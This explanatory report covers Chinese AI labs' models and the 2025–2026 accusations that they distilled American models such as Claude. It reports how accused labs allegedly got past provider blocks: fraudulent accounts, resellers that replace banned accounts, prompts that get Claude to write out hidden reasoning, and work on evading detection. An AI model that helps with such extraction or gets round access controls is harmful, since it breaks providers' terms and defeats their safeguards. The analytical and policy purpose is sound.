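Some of K2's gains came from rewritten training data. Moonshot had a language model rewrite high-quality texts in different styles so that K2 could learn the same facts from varied wording. In a test on an early version of K2, ten passes through the original texts produced 23.8% accuracy on a set of factual questions, while one pass through ten rewritten versions produced 28.9%. In describing the method, Moonshot identifies the rewriting model only as "a large language model". If it belonged to another company, part of this gain would come from distillation.

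### What changed in Kimi K3

K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2, and 104 billion of them are active. Moonshot AI calls it the first open model of its size. In most layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. The design refines Gated DeltaNet, earlier work by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. A second change, attention residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers.

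Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released the year before. Moonshot thus tested the main ideas at a small scale before using them in a model 58 times larger. The main new component is a compressed form of mixture of experts, which Raschka considers essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He adds that attention residuals bring small but consistent improvements, according to Moonshot's report, and increase the cost of training by about 4%.

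Moonshot estimates that K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, and attributes the gain to better data and training recipes as well as the new architecture. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on chips. If so, a Chinese lab is already using its own model to speed up part of its AI research. In *AI 2027*, faster AI research is the main benefit of stealing American weights.

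### Qwen's reach and Z.ai's claimed first

Alibaba's Qwen models matter more for their breadth than for any single method. The Qwen3 generation includes models with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, so a developer can pick one for a laptop or for a large server. In September 2025, Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models that people had made from Qwen. That count includes minor variants, and developers often choose Qwen because it is free and comes in a convenient size, so the count is evidence that Qwen is useful but not that it is close to the frontier.

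Even teams that train their own models borrow from Qwen's design. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, copies the depth, width and attention-head settings of three Qwen3 models as "established architectural baselines". Its larger models use DeepSeek's form of the mixture of experts. The team still trained all the weights itself, so the borrowing saved it only the work of finding good settings.

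In January 2026, Z.ai claimed a different kind of first, saying it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei chips. If the claim is accurate, Huawei's hardware and software can support a complete training run. But an image generator needs much less compute than a frontier language model, so GLM-Image does not show that Chinese labs could train the next Kimi or GLM flagship without Nvidia chips.

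Chinese labs quickly adopt one another's methods. Raschka notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and DeepSeek's method for stabilising hyper-connections. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced K3's 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. A lab that publishes an invention thus helps its domestic competitors within months, without the state having to pool research as it does in *AI 2027*.

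### American companies learn from Chinese models

American developers also use Chinese work. The best-documented case is Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase. According to Raschka, post-training began with examples from these models, and most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning. He also reports that Thinking Machines used Muon for the model's large matrices. Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that Inkling borrows the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-V3.

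Training Inkling on Kimi's answers was distillation, but it did not raise the kind of dispute that surrounds Chinese use of Claude. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot says it released the model to help future research and practical applications. The two practices are still technically similar. A few early examples from Kimi do not make Inkling a copy of it, and the same standard should apply to a Chinese model that learned partly from an American one. If K2.5 itself learned from Claude, as Moonshot's accusers suspect, then some of Claude's skill has reached Inkling through K2.5.

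Other American companies use Chinese weights directly. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. Companies often choose these models for price and convenience. Thinking Machines' choice is stronger evidence of quality, because a company with its own training team and access to Nvidia's latest chips judged a Chinese model good enough to help train its own.

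### What counts as frontier innovation?

People who disagree about whether China innovates often have different achievements in mind. A company can find a new source of capability, invent a method, match known capabilities at lower cost, or build a better product from existing models.

| Kind of innovation | What it requires | Chinese cases |
|---|---|---|
| New paradigm | A new source of capability that other labs reorganise their work around | None so far; DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes closest |
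| New method | A technique that solves a problem better than earlier ones | GRPO, latent attention, QK-Clip, Kimi Delta Attention |
| Cheaper route | Known capability with less compute or worse chips | DeepSeek-V3, Muon at large scale, GLM-Image |
| Better product | More value from models that already exist | Manus, Qwen's range of sizes |

The categories overlap, since most of the new methods also reduce costs. It helps to keep training costs separate from prices, as K3 shows. Moonshot claims to have trained it more efficiently than K2, but charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that K3, unlike R1, "was not priced as a discount substitute". Customers might therefore see K3 as a strong product at an ordinary price, even though researchers see a cheaper way to train such a model.

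Sceptics argue that Chinese labs have yet to originate a paradigm. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, in 2017. OpenAI then showed what very large-scale pretraining could do, and later released the first model trained to reason at length. Chinese labs improved on each of these after Americans had demonstrated it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, similarly argued in a 2024 interview that the real gap between China and the United States was one of originality versus imitation.

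Defenders of the Chinese labs can reply that originating a paradigm is a very high standard, since paradigms appear only every few years and most American labs have not originated one either. It is also hard to trace where an idea began when companies keep their methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1. These points explain why the record is short, but they do not show that a Chinese lab has originated a paradigm, and R1-Zero followed o1.

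How quickly a follower can reproduce a breakthrough is more useful for forecasting the lag. R1 followed o1-preview by just over four months, but DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's public product that the approach worked. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its most important models to itself, so a Chinese lab would have no such demonstration and would have to find the next step alone or steal it. Moonshot's work on Muon and QK-Clip is more relevant to that situation than R1 is, because Moonshot had no closed American product to follow for either, although Muon itself came from an American's public code.

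## How does distillation work, and what are Chinese labs accused of?

A lab could not have learned a fix like QK-Clip from a rival model's answers, but it could have learned much of the rival's skill at coding, mathematics or using tools. Distillation transfers such skills, and much distillation is uncontroversial. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions. OpenAI offers business customers tools for training custom models this way. But American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of distilling other companies' models without permission on a huge scale.

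### From a teacher's answers to a student's weights

Developers first choose prompts, which largely determine what the student model can learn. A team that wants a model to program better collects many variations of programming tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the kind of prompt the company says it saw in bulk. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill look like an attempt to build a training set.

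The teacher then responds to each prompt, and software stores its answers. Developers may request several answers per prompt, because language models generate text partly at random, so some answers are better than others.

Developers then filter the answers. A program can check math answers against known solutions and run tests on code, while another model can score answers to open-ended questions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an Alibaba paper from April 2025 that followed this process. The researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write training examples in various languages besides Chinese. They improved and graded the examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.

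Filtering becomes more important when the teacher model's owner tries to disrupt distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The agencies also report that Chinese labs already check answers for signs of such countermeasures.

In the last step, the developers train the student on the answers that passed, adjusting its weights to make each answer more likely in response to its prompt. The student can have a different architecture from the teacher and far fewer weights, because only text passes between them. It still needs a good pretrained base and enough compute for training. According to The Straits Times, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

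### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

At each point in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one token. A student learns more from each answer if its developers can see all the probabilities, not just the tokens the teacher picked.

Let pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position t, based on the prompt and the answer so far. With access to all the teacher's probabilities, developers can train the student to minimise this loss, a measure of its error:

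full-probability loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the less likely tokens count for more. If they have only the text, they use the token yₜ that the teacher actually wrote at each position:

text-only loss = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The full-probability loss is about 0.60, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.38 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. If the student sees only the teacher's written answer, "Canberra", the text-only loss is about 0.51, and it keeps falling until the student gives Canberra 100%. The student then learns the right answer, but not how confident the teacher was or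 that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

Over many answers, the two losses teach the student the same probabilities. A teacher that answers 100 times will write "Sydney" about eight times, so a student trained on all 100 answers will learn roughly the right probability. Developers can therefore get the same information from text, but they need many more queries.

Only someone who can run the teacher model can get all the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. That includes a lab distilling its own model and anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and, at most, the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Training a student to match all the teacher's probabilities also works directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies rarely do. Chinese labs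 that distilled Claude or GPT through the companies' services would therefore have learned from text. Someone who stole the weights could calculate every probability without querying the owner's service.

### Reasoning, grades and records of tool use

The most useful text from a teacher model is often its reasoning. The student model can learn from every step of a 2,000-token worked solution, but a bare answer of "42" gives it only a token or two to learn from. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the right answer, according to Antena 3.

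American companies hide much of their models' raw reasoning, so a distiller has to obtain it indirectly. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but it can still serve as a worked example.

A teacher can also grade. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning favours the better ones. The developers no longer minimise the student's distance from the teacher's text. They maximise the average score r that the teacher gives to the student's own answers y to a prompt x:

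objective = average of r(x, y)

If the teacher scores four of the student's answers 9, 6, 6 and 3, DeepSeek's GRPO formula turns these scores into advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which measure how many standard deviations each score is from the average. The student never trains on the teacher's own answers, so it can in principle surpass the teacher on tasks where judging an answer is easier than writing one. A Reuters story in The News defined distillation as this kind of grading alone, while most other accounts define it as training on the teacher's answers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using both methods.

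For agents, the valuable output is the record of a whole task, which shows what file the model opened, what command it ran, what came back and what it did next. Developers usually train the student to predict only the model's steps, not the tools' replies, because the student needs to learn how to act. In a February 2026 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for several agents working together on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A teacher can also write new tasks for a student to practise on, and Anthropic says that some distillers collect tens of thousands of such tasks for reinforcement learning.

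### The accusations in 2025 and early 2026

The first accusations followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against Chinese intellectual-property theft. Later in 2025, the US House committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, repeated this finding to the committee and called it corroborated by independent reporting. But the finding adds little to OpenAI's own claim, because the committee had relied on American industry. According to CyberScoop, industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases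 to buy dozens of accounts, and one of its sources was an unnamed OpenAI executive.

OpenAI sent the same committee a memo on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work. The company said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid their origin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI also claimed that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying reasoning to longer processes, in which they generate data, clean it on a large scale and then train models to prefer better answers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to reproduce Gemini's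 reasoning in languages other than English.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the labs used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any account Anthropic blocked.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, also accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named the three companies Anthropic had accused, TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported.

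In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distilling its models. According to a Reuters report on Euronext's website, Anthropic claimed there were more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic called this the largest known campaign of its kind against the company. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a US think tank that studies technological competition, lists the skills that Alibaba allegedly wanted to copy.

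| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged aims | Anthropic's stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading; uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that it traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision; later, Claude's reasoning | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
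| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use | Request data, infrastructure and a match with MiniMax's product plans |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents; software engineering; long tasks | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab |

DeepSeek is the best-known company in Anthropic's February disclosure but accounts for the fewest exchanges, less than 1% of the total. MiniMax accounts for almost 80%. These counts are only a rough guide to how much each company could have learned, because an exchange can be anything from a one-word grade to a long record of an agent's work.

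### The September advisory and later claims

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published the broadest accusation so far. They said six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in campaigns that formed "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the allegations, including those against Z.ai.

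| Company | Period | American models that the agencies name | Skills or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Legal work, writing, answering questions, agents |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | 18 names, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Software engineering, mathematics, post-training |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several versions of Claude; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
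| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, for MiniMax's M2 | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering, post-training |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine versions of Claude and GPT, for Step 4 | Coding, agents |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this wording is hedged, and that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. Reuters later found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models.

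In a rather sensational article, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal reports that Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. The article cites more than 23 million requests for Moonshot between May and July 2026 and 12.1 million for DeepSeek over two weeks in July. It calls the practice distillation, but forwarding a request would count as distillation only if the lab also trained a model on the answer. These second-hand figures deserve more caution than the ones Anthropic published in February.

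Reuters' November review drew on Chinese sources, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements. It found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use, and that companies were developing software to automate it and employing specialists to prepare the training material. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in July, found frequent distillation by researchers with military ties. In one case, a unit of the People's Liberation Army used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, because it considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material. The Jamestown Foundation, which contributed documents to the July review, adds that some Chinese research aims to make distillation harder to detect.

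### What the accusers could see

A company that runs a model can see the requests, the answers, and the account and payment details, but not what a customer does with the answers. Anthropic can therefore have good evidence that DeepSeek's researchers questioned Claude in a suspicious way, but it has to infer that they trained a model on the answers.

The inference is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the move is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger alongside the timing and the 13 million exchanges concentrated on coding and tool use.

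Some of the traffic may have been unrelated to training. The agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to write and analyse its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's access rules, but it was not distillation. The resellers also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and SCSP notes that using a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling. The totals therefore depend on how Anthropic classified requests. It says that distillation stands out by its volume, repetition and narrow focus, but outsiders cannot check its classifications.

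Anthropic's post contains totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt, but not the underlying logs, although Anthropic said it published its findings to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. SCSP describes the counts as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of its attributions, but it does not name the partners. Readers also have a reason to want an independent check because Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and used the same post to argue for export controls.

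The three agencies may have sources that the companies lack, but they name models and skills without giving the accounts, messages or documents that would let anyone else confirm their allegations. The allegations also don't corroborate Anthropic's case against Alibaba, because they concern activity in late 2025 and Anthropic describes a campaign from April to June 2026. The list for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without disguising who they are, and it appears to include one Google image model twice, the second time under its nickname, Nano Banana.

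The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development. A large campaign shows that a lab wanted the data badly, but not how much the data improved the lab's models. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile with the release dates of the models it names.

Reuters' evidence is easier to check because it comes from published papers in which Chinese researchers describe their own methods. The papers prove that Chinese teams, including one at Alibaba, trained models on OpenAI's output. But the examples Reuters describes involve smaller or specialised models, and none shows how a company trained its flagship model. A lab that had broken another developer's terms of use to train its flagship would have little reason to publish that.

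An auditor would need both the American company's logs and the Chinese lab's training data to settle the question, and neither side has offered access.

### Denials and the counter-charge

The clearest denial from any accused company came from Moonshot, which said in July 2026 that it had not built Kimi K3 through distillation. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature*'s referees covered only R1 and OpenAI's reasoning examples, so it does not address Anthropic's later claims. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the September advisory. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a convincing rebuttal would probably require disclosing training data they treat as a trade secret.

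The Chinese government has replied more forcefully, though not in more detail. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the September allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry addressed none of the allegations against individual companies and did not dispute the technical account of how requests reached American models.

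The commerce ministry replied on 9 September, calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis but also defending distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic and the three agencies, the main American accusers, also accept distillation as a legitimate technique. They object to distillation through fraudulent accounts and against a company's terms. The ministry came closest to addressing this objection when it complained that American companies abuse their market position by putting "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements, as Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports. The ministry was objecting to the rules, which doesn't show that Chinese companies followed them.

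The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. It had already made this accusation in July, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*. In September it added that the companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation, but it did not name the companies.

Thinking Machines fits the description, since it trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5, although it didn't need false accounts. Some other well-known cases don't fit it. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Cursor used the Chinese model itself, so it did not need to train a separate student model on Kimi's answers.

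Western critics have also accused the American companies of hypocrisy because they used other people's work to train their own models. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to the February accusations, which came five months after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works can be fair use and that it could not license enough text "at any price". Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese labs' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and received no answer before publication. The criticism weakens the companies' moral position, but it doesn't affect whether the Chinese labs did what they are accused of.

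In private, Chinese officials have been more accommodating than their ministries' statements suggest. According to The Straits Times, they told American officials at the July meetings in Chengdu that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output for training.

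## How much of Chinese capability does distillation explain?

Even proof that Chinese labs trained on American models' answers would not show how much weaker, or how much later, their models would have been without those answers. A team that lost access to Claude would turn to an open-weight teacher model, paid experts or its own model's best answers. Distillation of American models explains only the difference between the model the team built and the one it would have built with those substitutes.

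### How much text could the labs have collected?

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, so any estimate of volume needs an assumed length. The roughly 800,000 examples in R1's supervised post-training average about 5,400 tokens, which makes 5,000 a reasonable guess for worked reasoning. At that length, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges contain 0.75 billion tokens, about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. But 150,000 is also nearly a fifth of R1's 800,000 examples. The same data would be negligible in pretraining and substantial in post-training. (The comparison is only one of size, since DeepSeek says its own models wrote R1's reasoning examples.)

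| Company | Alleged exchanges | Billions of tokens at 1,000 each | At 5,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 17 | 85 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 | 65 | 325 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 | 144 | 720 |

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, did a similar calculation in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026). He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them from MiniMax's and Moonshot's campaigns. Olmo 3's set of supervised examples had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a set ten times that size reasonable. He therefore thinks these two campaigns could have meaningfully improved a model's post-training, while DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect on V4.

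The true volume of useful text could be lower, because an agent's successive requests repeat much of the same text and developers discard answers that fail their checks. It could also be higher, because the counts leave out accounts that Anthropic missed and queries to other companies' models.

On any of these assumptions, the alleged exchanges with Claude are too few to have supplied most of a Chinese model's general knowledge. Even at 25,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would equal 2% of the 36 trillion tokens it used to train Qwen3-Max. But a small amount of data can matter a lot in post-training. DeepSeek started R1's post-training with only a few thousand examples, so measuring the value of distilled data takes experiments rather than token counts.

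### What does a student model learn?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style more than its abilities. Human raters judged the models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

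That study predates models that write out long reasoning. DeepSeek tested distillation from this newer kind of model while developing R1. It trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that version solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. A second version, fine-tuned on R1's examples with no reinforcement learning, solved 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. For a model of this size, distillation took less computing power than reinforcement learning and produced better results. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing level of capability might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

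Later experiments suggest the gain depends heavily on how capable the student already is. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from small or mid-sized GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, whereas training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. The starting score below 1% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form before this training, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

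*DistillGuard* (2026) found that distillation barely changed the math score of a model that could already reason. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 68.4% of 500 MATH problems before distillation from a larger Qwen model and 67.8% afterwards. Training on the larger model's answers without their reasoning lowered the score to 31.4%, so poorly chosen distillation data can damage a good model. Because both models came from the same family, the smaller one probably had less to learn than a Chinese model would from Claude.

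The transfer can also fail between different architectures. *M1* (2025) describes a small model built on the Mamba architecture instead of the usual transformer. The researchers first trained it to copy a small distilled version of R1 directly, but it solved only 38% of the same type of 500-problem set. They suspect that eight billion training tokens were too few. They succeeded by first teaching the model ordinary mathematics, then fine-tuning it on reasoning models' solutions. The fine-tuning added 29 percentage points.

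An American frontier model may also be replaceable as a teacher. In *Probing to Refine* (2026), students taught by Meta's open Llama 3 70B typically scored within 1 to 2% of students taught by Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size, one trained to reason. The reasoning model was the better teacher for open-ended work, but its advantage largely disappeared when the task was to choose from fixed labels. The paper concludes that a teacher's fit to the task matters more than its benchmark score. Lambert makes a similar point about much larger projects in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post he wrote after K3's launch. He says the teams behind leading open sets of reasoning examples have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected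 model often works better.

None of these experiments used a student model close to K3's size. They are evidence about how distillation works, but we can't use them to work out how many points it added to a Chinese flagship model.

### A head start for reinforcement learning

Frontier labs now follow supervised training with extensive reinforcement learning, which uses different data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation mainly supplies "cold-start" data, the examples a model needs before it can learn from its own attempts. A rival's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts because they don't indicate which of the model's own behaviors to reinforce.

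A simple calculation shows what the head start is worth. As in GRPO, suppose a model attempts each problem 16 times and learns nothing if all the attempts fail. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

Here p is the chance of solving the problem in one attempt. If p is 0.1%, only 1.6% of the groups contain a success, and nearly all the computation is wasted. If distilled examples raise p to 20%, 97% of the groups contain one. Without those examples, the lab could let the model try the problem 1,000 times, which at p = 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. It could then train the model on the correct answers and repeat. According to the Zyphra essay, this method works perfectly well but uses compute somewhat inefficiently. The cold start adds much less for problems the model already solves occasionally.

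Distilled answers therefore partly replace chips, which is why they especially appeal to Chinese labs. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and notes that getting around an API ban is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He also points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, which no outside model can do for it. In his later post, he expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

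One finding supports a larger role for distillation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compared the internal workings of models trained by reinforcement learning with those of models trained on a teacher's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning mostly taught a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already had, whereas demonstrations changed the reasoning mechanisms themselves. Distillation could therefore give a student model abilities that it would be slow to develop alone.

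Two models are evidence that a lab can manage without such a teacher. R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples in post-training. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Do your capabilities homework*, Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to roughly frontier level without distillation and with little AI-generated data. According to the Zyphra essay, however, Microsoft probably could not have removed every AI-written solution from its web data. Microsoft also has far more compute than any Chinese start-up, so its success is weak evidence of how long Moonshot would take to do the same.

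### Can outsiders detect the teacher?

A model trained on another model's answers sometimes adopts that model's name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 answered "Claude" in four of ten trials on 17 July 2026, the day after its launch, when asked who it was with no other instructions. Three days later it no longer did so, which suggests that Moonshot had corrected the public service. The post also summarises tests by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who got K3 to produce exact version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which the real Claude models do not give when describing themselves.

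Such slips are evidence that K3's training data included text by or about Claude, but they don't show how it got there. It could have come from AI-written text on the web, which is plentiful, or from software code, which often contains version names. American models make the same mistake. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, mentions earlier reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. *Who do LLMs self identify as* found similar errors in Claude Opus 4.8, also on Chinese prompts. Nobody takes these errors as proof that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. However, the second study also found that several earlier Kimi models claimed to be Claude unusually consistently.

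Tests of behaviour gave mixed results. When researchers put models in situations that rewarded lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a characteristic phrase about being direct "with you" in 88% of its answers, while K3 used such phrases in 11%. K3 barely changed its style when told that it was Claude, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.2 began to sound like an exaggerated version of Claude. K3 was about as honest as Claude in these tests, but so was GPT-5.2. Greenblatt found K3's statements of its values similar to Claude's and its hidden reasoning closer in style to OpenAI's models. These results don't show what percentage of a model's capability comes from distillation, because a model can pick up a teacher's name from a few thousand examples and learn little else from it, or learn a lot from examples filtered to remove the name.

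### The test of dates

A lab can only distill a model that already exists. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but all three came out after that. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions. Readers can check this against the release dates that Epoch AI records.

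| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed American models newly available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and 20 January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, probably "GPT-4 Mini" |
| V3, first update | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, update | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4, probably "GPT-4 Nano" |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

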